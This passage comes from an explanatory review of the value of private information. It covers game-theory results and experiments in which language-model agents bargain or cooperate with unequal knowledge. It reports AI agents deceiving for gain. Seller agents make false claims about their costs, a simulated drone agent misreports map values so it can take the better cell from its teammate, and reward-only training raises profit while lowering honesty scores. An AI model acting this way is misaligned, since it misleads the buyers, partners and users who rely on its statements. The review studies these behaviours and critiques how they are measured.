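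Renault also gives a game in which partial disclosure is best. Player 2 has three columns. Left gives player 1 4 points in state A and none in B, and middle gives none in A and 4 in B. Right gives player 1 2 points if player 1's row matches the state (top for A, bottom for B) and takes 2 if it does not. If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 picks whichever of left and middle gives player 1 nothing. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 picks right, which averages zero. Player 1 does better by picking a row at the start, the matching one with probability 3/4, and playing it every round. After seeing top, player 2 thinks A is 75 percent likely. Player 2 then loses an average of 3 points with left and 1 with middle or right, so player 1 is sure of averaging at least 1.

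| Game, with both states equally likely | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best long-run plan | Value of private information per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 wins at the two corners | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Player 1 loses at the two corners | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

How openly an agent behaves is a poor guide to how much it earns from its information. In the first game, player 1 looks just like a player who knows nothing. In the second, it is completely transparent and still profits from having known first.

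### The seller's gain and the customers' loss

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain from information equals the other side's loss, but this need not be true when a seller learns about buyers. Suppose a seller with no costs faces buyers whose values for a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each buyer knows only their own value. At a price *p*, a fraction 1 − *p* of them buy, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) per buyer, which is highest at *p* = 1/2. If the seller could see every buyer's value, it would charge each buyer that value.

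| | Seller | Buyers | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller cannot see values | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Seller sees every value | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Change | +1/4 | −1/8 | +1/8 |

Half of the seller's gain comes from existing buyers, who now pay more. The other half comes from people who value the product at less than 1/2 and did not buy at the single price. They now buy it but gain nothing, because they pay exactly what it is worth to them. A regulator who measured harm by the seller's gain would overstate the customers' loss by a factor of two, while one who looked only at total surplus would see an improvement. The seller's gain, the customers' loss and the change in total surplus therefore need to be measured separately.

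The link between them is looser than this example suggests. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, asked what can happen when a seller has partial information, enough to sort customers into groups and charge each group its own price. One of their examples has five kinds of customers in equal numbers, who value a product at $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. With 15 customers of each kind and no costs, the possibilities include these:

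| What the seller can see | Prices | Seller | Customers | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 | $135 | $45 | $180 |
| Every customer's value | $1 to $5 | $225 | $0 | $225 |
| Three groups that favor customers | $1, $2 and $3 | $135 | $90 | $225 |
| Two groups that harm customers | $4 and $5 | $135 | $0 | $135 |

The favorable grouping mixes a few high-value customers in with many low-value ones. Its first group has all 15 of the $1 customers and three of each other kind. The seller earns $27 from this group by charging either $1, which all 27 people pay, or $3, which nine pay, so it may as well charge $1. The second group has 12 of the $2 customers and eight of each higher-value kind, and the third has the remaining four of each of the top three kinds.

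A harmful grouping could put all the $5 customers, ten of the $3 customers, and eight each of the $2 and $1 customers in one group, and everyone else in a second. The seller can then do no better than to charge $5 in the first group and $4 in the second. At those prices, everyone who buys pays their full value.

Bergemann and colleagues proved that some grouping produces every split in which the seller earns at least what it would with a single price, customers don't lose by buying, and total surplus stays within its maximum. In the last two rows, the seller's information is worth nothing to the seller. Yet customers gain $45 in one case and lose $45 in the other. Data on a firm's profits could not tell these cases apart. (The full range is not always available to a firm with several products. Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, work out when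 it is.)

### Choosing what the other side learns

Whoever sorts the customers decides who benefits, so controlling information can matter as much as having it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes such control with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but must report the result truthfully.

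The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent if the investigation always finds the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for the 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are not. The judge knows these rates, sees that a defendant with this result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and convicts. This raises the conviction rate to 60 percent without anyone lying.

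This is another example of the concave hull. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The hull of this payoff function rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, so its value at a belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no worse off than having no evidence, but the judge gets 30 more verdicts wrong per 100 cases than with full evidence. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases. With the investigation, the judge convicts all 30 guilty people and acquits 40 of the 70 innocent ones, so is again right in 70 cases. The other 30 innocent people go to prison, and neither side's payoff includes their loss.

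A sales agent that chooses which inspection to order for a used car, and then passes on the report, is in much the same position as the prosecutor. A check for false statements would find nothing. But the example relies on the strong assumption that the prosecutor commits to an investigation before knowing its result and cannot hide the result afterward. It therefore doesn't describe an agent that already knows about the defect and can stay silent. The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's standard. Robertson found that when judges dread convicting the innocent, the prosecutor benefits only if it does not underestimate that dread. If this judge required 60 percent certainty instead of 50, the investigation above would produce no convictions.

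### Information rent and unavoidable losses

In the pricing example, the buyers had private information too, because only they knew what the product was worth to them. The 1/8 they kept under the single price is their information rent, the gain someone gets because the other side cannot see what they know. It disappears when the seller can see every buyer's value.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, derived a formula for this rent that holds under any rules of bargaining. A buyer who values a product at 80 cents can always act like one who values it at 79 cents. They would then get the product just as often and on the same terms, and be one cent better off each time. So the 80-cent buyer must expect to gain more than the 79-cent buyer, by about one cent times the chance of a trade. Adding up these steps gives the rent:

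rent of a buyer with value *v* = gain of the lowest-value buyer + the sum, over all values up to *v*, of the chance of trading at that value

At a fixed price of 50 cents, every buyer with a value above 50 cents is certain to trade, so a buyer with a value of 80 cents earns a rent of 30 cents. Sellers with private costs earn a rent in the same way.

When both sides have private information, these rents can add up to more than the trade is worth. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If trade took place whenever the value exceeded the cost, the surplus would average 1/6 per meeting. The buyer and seller would each receive an average rent of 1/6, so an outside party would have to supply the other 1/6.

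Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the problem is general. No bargaining rules can make every worthwhile trade happen if the two sides' possible values overlap and have no gaps, each side can walk away, and nobody subsidizes the trade. In the evenly spread case, the best possible rules produce a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. They miss nearly half of the worthwhile trades but lose only about 16 percent of the possible surplus, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones.

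One simple game reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 40 cents asks for about 52 cents, a buyer with a value of 60 cents offers about 48, and they miss a trade worth 20 cents. Neither side's agent is to blame for this. Honesty alone would not help either, because a broker could get both sides to report truthfully only by applying rules that lose the same trades.

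So a regulator should not expect zero lost surplus, even from well-behaved agents, but the size of the unavoidable loss varies. If the seller's cost can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's value only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) finds that full efficiency is sometimes possible if the value people place on the product depends on how much money they have, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that it does not.

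### When the calculation fails

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing both sides' payoffs and what the uninformed side believed at the start. The value of the information can depend heavily on that belief. In Aumann and Maschler's game, played once, the information is worth 1/4 if both states are equally likely. If player 2 thinks state A is 90 percent likely, an informed player 1 earns 0.10 and an uninformed one 0.09, so the same information is worth only 0.01. Faster computation does not remove the need for these inputs. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes a method that can recompute about ten times a second when a pursued vehicle should reveal its target, but the method takes the payoffs and starting beliefs as given.

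Even if the payoffs are unknown, an analyst can set a ceiling on what information is worth. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, define the distance between two states of knowledge as the largest difference that switching between them could make to the value of any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. When one player learns the result of a fair coin toss, that distance is 1. A game in which the player guesses the result, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, reaches this ceiling. In principle, an auditor could use such a ceiling to judge a set of customer data before knowing how a firm would use it. But the ceiling applies only to zero-sum games, and for most data it would probably be far above the actual gain.

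Outside zero-sum games, private information may have no single value, because a game can have several equilibria. If information moves the rice sale from the $1.50 equilibrium to the $1.95 one, it seems to be worth 45 cents to the seller, or minus 45 cents if it moves the sale the other way. Language models that bargain may not reach any equilibrium, and they do not always profit from information the way the theory predicts.

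Information can hurt the side that has it, even when a game has a single equilibrium. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, only the side that receives it, only the other side, or nobody. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, mention games with a first-mover advantage, in which the second player does worse by seeing the first player's move. A rice seller who commits to $1.95 has this advantage over a buyer who sees the price before answering.

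Used cars show how large the effect can be. In Autor's figures, half the cars are lemons. Suppose sellers can charge the most buyers will pay. If owners knew no more than buyers, every car would sell for $1,500, and owners, who value the average car at $1,200, would gain $300 each. When owners know the quality, and buyers know that they do, only lemons sell. Their owners gain $200 each, an average of $100 over all cars. This is $200 less than owners would gain without private information, so the information is worth minus $200 a car to them.

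Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to comparisons of this kind because they compare the equilibria of different games. Neyman proves that if both situations belong to one larger game, and only one player's information improves, that player cannot end up worse off. In the used-car market, owners lose because buyers know that the owners know each car's quality. Suppose one owner learns the quality in secret while buyers still pay $1,500. That owner keeps a good car and sells a lemon at a gain of $700, for an average gain of $350, which is $50 more than an uninformed owner makes. The buyer loses $250 on average. A matched run on a sales agent could therefore show a gain of $50 or a loss of $200 from the same information, depending on whether customers know the agent has it.

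## Bargaining experiments that change what one side knows

Several research groups have had language models negotiate a price or a contract in matched runs, giving an agent private information in some runs and withholding it in others. The extra information helped the agent in some experiments and hurt it in others.

### An exploitation index

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe 15 ways in which groups of agents can go wrong, one of which is the exploitation of information asymmetry. Their formal definition compares how the agents behave when agent *i* uses information that others lack (*π*) with how they would behave if *i* had no such advantage (*π*′). Exploitation occurs if

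*U*ᵢ(*π*) > *U*ᵢ(*π*′) and *W*(*π*) < *W*(*π*′)

where *U*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff and *W* is the welfare or performance of the whole group. In other words, the agent gains from its information while the group loses.

In their experiment, a supplier agent and a purchaser agent negotiated for up to ten rounds, with the supplier speaking first, and a deal closed when both named the same price. The supplier knew its unit cost, *c*, and the purchaser knew the most it would pay, *m*. In the control runs, that was all the supplier knew. In other runs it also had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, or firm knowledge that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or all of this plus the exact value of *m*. Huang and colleagues scored each deal at a price *p* with an index:

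*I* = (*p* − *c*)/(*m* − *c*)

This is the supplier's surplus share under another name. It was highest when the supplier knew *m*, in both of the settings they tried.

| Block | Cost | Purchaser's limit | Price at an even split | Highest index | Price at that index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $120 | $80 | 0.56 | $84.80 |
| B | $70 | $150 | $110 | 0.68 | $124.40 |

In block A, a supplier that knew the purchaser's exact budget got only $4.80 more than an even split. According to the paper's description of this condition, the supplier would open just below $120 and make only a token concession, which would have put the index close to 1.

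The index is a surplus share, so measuring what the information was worth requires subtracting the share from the control run. If the supplier in block A would have taken 50 percent without knowing the budget, the information was worth $4.80 to it, but if it would have taken 60 percent, the information cost it $3.20. The control matters here because the index did not rise steadily with information. Compared with the control, the vague hint lowered the index slightly in block A and raised it in block B.

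The index excludes failed negotiations and deals at exactly *m*, in which the supplier takes everything. A supplier that gets 68 percent of the surplus when it makes a deal, but makes a deal only two times in three, averages 45 percent across all negotiations. Leaving out failed negotiations is a real concern because Huang and colleagues report that agreement in block B fell to almost nothing when the supplier knew about the urgency and the lack of alternatives but not the budget, a result they call a complete market failure.

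Three runs per group are weak support for that conclusion. If one negotiation in four failed regardless of what the supplier knew, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that all three runs failed in at least one of the eight groups. Huang and colleagues also note in a caption that their data do not establish which group of runs belongs to which condition, so even the link between the collapse and moderate asymmetry is uncertain. They write that only the supplier's knowledge changed within a block, but they describe the purchaser as facing a deadline in one condition and having no alternatives in the next. If the control purchaser was under no such pressure, the runs are not matched.

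The formal definition has a different problem. If *W* is the total surplus, the formula doesn't count a pure transfer from one side to the other as exploitation. Suppose the supplier's information moves the price in block B from $110 to $124.40. The purchaser loses the $14.40 that the supplier gains, and the total surplus stays at $80. By the formula there was no exploitation, even though the index rose from 0.50 to 0.68. The same is true in the uniform pricing example, where the seller took 1/8 from buyers while raising total surplus. One could define *W* to include fairness, but then the result depends on how much weight fairness gets. The sentence that introduces the formula is broader, since it counts a worse outcome for other agents *or* for the group. Replacing *W* with the other side's payoff would make the formula consistent with that sentence.

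### The side that knew less won

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, the grocery negotiations described earlier, with 320 trials for each of five models. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and an offer. As soon as the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The seller's limit always came from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so a worthwhile deal was always possible. The agents reached one at least 97 percent of the time.

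In every case, the side that knew both limits got the smaller share of the surplus, which was the reverse of what the researchers expected. They report a "seller advantage", which is the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. When only the seller knew both limits, this figure was negative for every model. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B came closest to an even split, at −0.17, followed by GPT-5.5 at −0.19 and GPT-5.2 at −0.33, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both stood at −0.41. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller advantage was between +0.25 and +0.36.

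Like the exploitation index, the seller advantage includes whatever the seller would have got anyway, but the published averages make it possible to subtract that amount. The last two columns of the next table give the results. Each share in the table counts a failed negotiation as zero.

| Model | Seller's share, knowing only its own limit | Seller's share, also knowing the buyer's | Value to the seller | Value to the buyer of knowing the seller's limit |
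|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.29 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.33 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 0.41 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.18 | −0.06 |

After the subtraction, inside knowledge lowers sellers' results by nearly the same amount for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, 0.15 and 0.18. GPT-5.5 seems to handle that knowledge far better when judged by the seller advantage alone, but its sellers also do better when they know only their own limit.

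The prediction that the informed side captures most of the surplus comes from games in which one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or hold out strategically. Simultaneous offers give neither side that power, so an informed seller that fails to take nearly everything has not necessarily made a mistake. Doing *worse* than an uninformed seller is harder to justify. Nobody told the buyer that the seller knew its limit, so the seller could have ignored the information and bargained as before. By Neyman's argument, private information that the other side doesn't know about can't hurt a player who uses it well, so the loss must come from how the models bargain.

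(One small difference between the conditions weakens the comparison. When neither side knew the other's limit, the buyer's instructions mentioned that the seller was uncertain too. When the seller knew, that sentence was missing.)

### The pull of the opening offer

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the reversal to anchoring, the tendency of an early number to pull the final one toward it. One of their published dialogues, between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, shows how this can work. The buyer wanted a six-pack of water and would pay up to $4.88. It knew the seller would accept $3.03 but opened at $3.50, giving away a quarter of the surplus before the seller spoke. The seller did not know the buyer's limit and opened at $4.75. They settled on $4.10 in the third round, almost halfway between the opening offers, and the seller got 58 percent of the surplus.

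On this account, the informed side's claims about costs and market prices don't move the price because they aren't credible. The other side's opening offer isn't scrutinized because it contains no claim that anyone could doubt. There may also be a simpler reason. A seller who doesn't know what the buyer would pay can start from a stronger position by opening near the top of the possible range, while one who knows that the limit is $2.40 may see no point in asking for $3.00. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers never fixed the opening offers.

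Anchoring also appears in a more complicated bargain, a car sale in which two agents negotiated ten terms, including the price, model, delivery date, trade-in value and warranty (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026). Each agent had its own random priorities. An informed agent also received a list that sorted the other side's priorities into critical, important and flexible, with advice on how to use them as leverage. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract).

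| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the seller's loss is only about 1.7 standard errors and could be chance. Informing the buyer had no clear effect on either score. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open model, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and lowered the seller's by 0.016.

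The rise in failed negotiations could change these results. If the averages cover only completed deals, as those in the paper's second experiment do, then counting each failure as zero eliminates the buyer's gain and raises the seller's loss to about 0.07, so informing the seller would have helped neither side.

Cosentino and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' private reasoning. They used another language model to extract what each agent believed about the other side's priorities, and by the middle of a negotiation more than 70 percent of an informed buyer's beliefs were correct. They take this as evidence that the agents understood their counterparts and failed only at using what they knew. That is probably true, but the agents had been given the other side's priorities in their instructions, so the accuracy may show little more than that they had read them.

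The evidence about their offers is stronger. A good negotiator concedes something the other side wants in exchange for something the negotiator wants more. When these agents moved an offer toward the other side's wishes, the terms they cared about most usually did not improve. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price (within $1,000) as sellers who did not. Sellers were generally the more accommodating side, so they may have used a list of the buyer's wishes to decide what to concede.

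The final price of a sedan depended heavily on the first price mentioned, and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. As a remedy, the researchers tried making both agents write down one concession and one demand before every offer. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals were no more efficient.

### Who gets to make the offer

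Bargainers profit more reliably from information when they can make a final offer. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In its bargaining game, a seller with a known cost and a buyer with a known value take turns, and the last message can only be an acceptance or a rejection. In a two-message game, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it.

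When the seller made the offer, telling only the seller the buyer's value raised the seller's average gain for all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten. This is close to what theory predicts. A seller that can only accept or reject an offer should accept any price above its cost, so knowing the buyer's value does not help it.

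However, the comparison changes what both sides know. In the baseline, both sides knew that a mutually profitable price existed. In the seller-only condition, the seller learned the exact figures, but the buyer no longer had that information about the price. Some of the seller's gain may therefore come from the buyer knowing less.

The order of moves can matter more than what each side knows. In a two-message game where both sides knew everything, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3 percent of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when the buyer did. With six messages, the gap narrowed to 74.5 versus 32.6 percent. For Grok 4.7, the gap stayed wide with six messages, at 98.7 versus 17.4 percent.

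Erdogan and colleagues also ran an auction that comes closer to a matched run. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and everyone knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. The researchers then gave the exact figures to the buyers only, to the sellers only, or to both. The informed side's share of the gains rose in all four models they tested this way, so the reversal in the grocery experiment does not hold for language models in general.

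A side that gets a bigger share of the gains does not always earn more, however, because the total can shrink. In the main auction experiment, giving everyone exact figures led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, and many worthwhile trades fell through. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gains from completed trades fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the possible total. A side that had received half of the gains would then need 74 percent of them to earn as much.

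A third game, in which two agents barter goods, produced losses of the kind that the formula from Huang and colleagues describes. GPT-6 Sol's agents were given exact values for the other side's preferences instead of a ranking. In markets where the second agent had more room to profit at the first one's expense, this made the second agent better off by 11.1 percent of the possible gains and the first worse off by 22.5 percent. The total fell even though both agents had received the same kind of information, so an auditor who saw only the outcome might take this for an abuse of private information. With Claude Sonnet 5, both agents gained from the exact values.

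The published intervals understate the uncertainty in these results because they cover differences between markets but not variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. The bargaining game also used only 15 pairs of costs and values.

### Misleading without gaining

Too much honesty does not explain why some agents failed to profit from their knowledge. On the honesty scale from 0 to 4 described earlier, informed agents in the grocery negotiations averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also scored how credulous the uninformed agents were, from 0 (ignoring or questioning everything the other side says) through 2 (judging its claims critically) to 4 (trusting it even against one's own interest). Uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, which is slightly too trusting.

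In the paper's price data, the trusting side got the better deal. This contradicts a claim made at one point in the paper that the trusting side made the damaging concessions.

The researchers also present as evidence a plot of each model's average honesty against its average surplus share, but the plot can't show whether lying gets a model a larger share. Honesty varies between models, while the share stays within 0.01 of the same value, about one half. But each model was bargaining with a copy of itself. When nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, the two sides' shares add up to almost 1, so their average has to be close to one half however much either side lies.

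Individual dialogues give mixed evidence on whether sellers gain by lying about their limits. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30 and sold it at that price, capturing 74 percent of the surplus. A GPT-5.2 seller volunteered its true minimum of $1.20 for some bananas and still sold them for $1.55, capturing 44 percent. These examples are hand-picked and come from different models. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would keep the seller and both price limits the same and change only whether the seller may make false claims about its costs.

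A false claim can also lose money for the agent that makes it. In a negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce in full, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer would pay up to $26.60. The buyer offered $25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would earn it $2.60, but told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. The buyer then privately estimated the cost at somewhat above $25 and raised its offer to $26. Accepting would have earned the seller $3.60, but in the last message it said that $26 was also below its cost and rejected the offer, so neither side earned anything. Erdogan and colleagues caution that one example does not establish that the seller meant to deceive, or that its claim changed the buyer's behavior.

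Cases like these show why a single number may not be enough for a regulator, because tests based on payoffs and tests based on messages can disagree. A payoff test would clear the Opus 4.7 seller in the grocery experiment, because its private information was worth −0.18 to it, but a message test would flag it. Huang and colleagues' proposed definition of exploitation would also clear the Sonnet 5 seller because it gained nothing, even though the buyer missed a worthwhile purchase after hearing a false statement.

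### Training for profit

An agent that gains nothing from misleading people may start to gain from it after more training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain for profit. The reward after each practice negotiation was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no term for honesty. In the runs below, the learning side bargained against an untrained copy of the model and knew both limits. GRPO and CISPO are two reinforcement learning methods that differ mainly in how they restrain each update to the model.

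| Side that learned | Method | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Every price moved a long way in favor of the side that learned, and every honesty score fell.

Training seems to have taught the buyer, at least, both to use its information and to bargain harder. GRPO training raised the buyer's surplus share by 0.34 when it knew the seller's limit and by 0.14 when it did not, so the information became worth about 0.20 more to the buyer. With CISPO, the difference was 0.28. In the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, a related model, knowing the limit lowered buyers' share by 0.06, so an improvement of this size could turn a loss into a clear gain. Some of the improvement may only reflect practice, because the buyer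 had trained in the informed condition.

The seller's results are more worrying for customers. With CISPO, the seller's share rose by 0.18, the buyer's fell by 0.66, and the proportion of negotiations ending in a deal fell by 0.28. Each completed deal is worth exactly 1 in these units, so the two changes in share should add up to the change in the deal rate, but they add up to −0.48. Some of the published figures must be wrong or cover different sets of negotiations, so the exact sizes are uncertain, though the direction of the changes is not in doubt.

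The measured fall in honesty may partly reflect higher asking prices. In one pair of dialogues about a bag of salt, the untrained seller said it wanted to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50. After training, the seller said it was looking for a fair price that benefited both parties and asked for $7.00, which was more than the buyer's limit of $6.17. The wording is almost the same, but the judge model gave the first seller a 2 for honesty and the second a 0, apparently because of the price. If this happened often, the finding that profit and dishonesty go together is partly built into the measure. Having people score the messages with the prices removed could settle this.

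### Why the results differ

The rules of the game explain part of the disagreement. An informed agent gains when it can make one final offer, because it knows the other side's limit. In a longer exchange, opening offers have more influence, and an agent that knows this limit may open too modestly. Whether the sides make offers simultaneously or in turn may matter less, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw similar results in some preliminary runs with alternating offers.

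The kind of information matters too. Knowing the other side's price limit helps an agent take more of a fixed surplus. A list of the other side's priorities can also help it find a contract that suits both sides better. In the car negotiations, the two sides' combined score rose from 1.096 when neither had such a list to 1.148 when both did. An accommodating agent can easily use that list to benefit the other side.

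The experiments also differ in their instructions to agents. Erdogan and colleagues told their agents to maximize their own gains. The prompt template for the grocery negotiations contains no such instruction, and the rice seller's persona aims for "a modest profit". Cosentino and colleagues told their agents to maximize their own results, but they also told them that making a deal was important and, as the conversation went on, to converge on one. They set each agent's walk-away point at the worst contract it was allowed to sign, so nearly any deal was better than none. An agent under such instructions may give away an advantage because it is following its prompt.

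Differences in model ability can't fully explain why information helped more in some experiments than in others. It helped most clearly in the experiment with the most recent models, but those same ten models gained from a secret when they made the offer and mostly did not when they received it. Nobody has run the same models through all of these games, which would help show how much of the difference is due to the model.

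A regulator therefore can't assume that a reassuring result for one agent holds for another, or even for the next version of the same agent. An agent that tested as harmless could become harmful if the shop added a sentence about profit to the prompt, let the agent make the last offer, or trained the model on its sales. A useful test would have to use the shop's own prompt, rules and current model, and would need repeating whenever the shop changed any of them.

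## Experiments on concealment from partners, buyers and the agent's own user

People who haggle don't expect each other to reveal their price limits, but other dealings depend on candor. Teammates rely on each other's reports, online shoppers rely on product listings, and users of AI assistants rely on their recommendations. Researchers have put language models in each of these trusted positions to test whether they abuse the trust. It is harder to measure how much the model, or anyone else, gains from the abuse.

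### Counting lies and measuring what they earn

Huang and colleagues define concealment formally. Suppose an agent privately observes *o*. Let *T*(*o*) be a truthful report of everything in *o* that matters to the task, and let *σ*(*m*) be what a message *m* reveals. Then

withholding: *σ*(*m*) is only part of *σ*(*T*(*o*))

false report: *m* is a message that a truthful agent would never send after observing *o*

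If a car seller knows that the brakes are worn and the clutch slips, mentioning only the brakes is withholding, and calling the clutch new is a false report. On the honesty scale in the grocery experiment, withholding scored 2 and a false report scored 0. Huang and colleagues call either one *strategic* if, compared with truthful reporting, it raises the agent's expected payoff without raising the group's payoff.

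A researcher can tell whether a message is false by checking it against the facts, but telling whether it is strategic also requires knowing what would have happened under truthful reporting. Counting lies is not enough, because lying more does not always improve an agent's results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models made competing bids, and permission to deceive made them lie more often but not win more often. One group of stronger models won 80 percent of the time when their instructions did not mention deception and 66 percent when the instructions permitted it.

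The number of lies also depends on how often an agent could gain by lying. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests agents that announce a move, such as how many fish they will catch, and then choose what to do. For every possible set of announcements, it works out whether an agent would gain by breaking its word, then counts lies as a share of the cases where it would. A model that lies in 10 percent of all cases may be lying every time it could gain by it.

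*When Agents Lie* (2026) links broken announcements to payoffs. Three models played six games in mixed groups. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which led to gaps in their earnings that appeared immediately and lasted for all ten rounds. But the models may also differ in other ways, so these gaps do not measure how much any one model gains by lying.

A matched run with forced disclosure would measure that, by giving the other side the true facts in one of the two runs:

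agent's gain from concealment = its payoff when it reports freely − its payoff under disclosure

other side's loss = its payoff under disclosure − its payoff when the agent reports freely

The other side must trust what it hears equally in both runs, or the comparison will partly measure a change in trust.

### A drone that misreports the map

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1 (a hazard), 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator chooses four target cells and sends them only to drone 1, which can see the whole map. Drone 1 relays the cells and their values to drone 2, which has no other source of information. Drone 2 picks a cell, and drone 1 then picks from the rest. Their instructions are to maximize the team's score first and their own score second.

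These rules reward drone 1 for lying about which cell is best. If the best two cells are worth 2 and 1, the team can score 3 whichever drone takes the cell worth 2. Drone 2 picks first, so after an honest report it will take that cell. If drone 1 makes that cell look worse than the other, drone 1 gets it without lowering the team's score.

Drone 1 reported 128 values over eight trials, and 72 were false. The share of false values per trial ranged from 37.5 to 75 percent. Most of the distortions were small. The most common were reporting a 2 as a 1 and a 1 as a 2, which was enough to steer drone 2 to the worse cell.

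Huang and colleagues count false reports but do not measure what drone 1 gained from them. However, they print one trial in enough detail to work out its payoffs. In all four rounds, drone 1 reported a cell with a value of 1 as a 2, drone 2 took that cell, and drone 1 took the real 2. The last two rows of the next table are calculations that assume drone 2 always takes the cell with the highest reported value, as it did in this trial.

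| | False reports | Drone 1's score | Drone 2's score | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As played | 9 of 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| True values disclosed | 0 of 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| One lie per round (the 2 reported as a 0) | 4 of 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Drone 1 gained 4 points from its false reports and drone 2 lost 4, so the team's total did not change. The trial fits Huang and colleagues' definition of strategic misreporting, which allows the group's payoff to stay the same, but not their definition of exploiting information asymmetry, which requires it to fall. Drone 1 could have gained just as much with fewer than half as many false reports, so the false-report rate is a poor measure of the gain even within a single trial.

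One of the nine false reports is hard to explain as strategy and may have been a mistake. In the last round, drone 1 reported a hazard as a 1. This gained it nothing, and if drone 2 had gone there, the team would have scored 1 instead of 3. Huang and colleagues describe the misreporting as a calibrated response to the drones' competing incentives, but they never varied the incentives. Two more sets of runs on the same maps would help. Having the coordinator send the true values straight to drone 2 would measure the gain from misreporting, and giving drone 1 no score of its own would show how many false reports are just errors. *Four Bridges* (2026) likewise gives one agent private information about its environment, but assigns no deceptive role.

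### Sellers who know what they are selling

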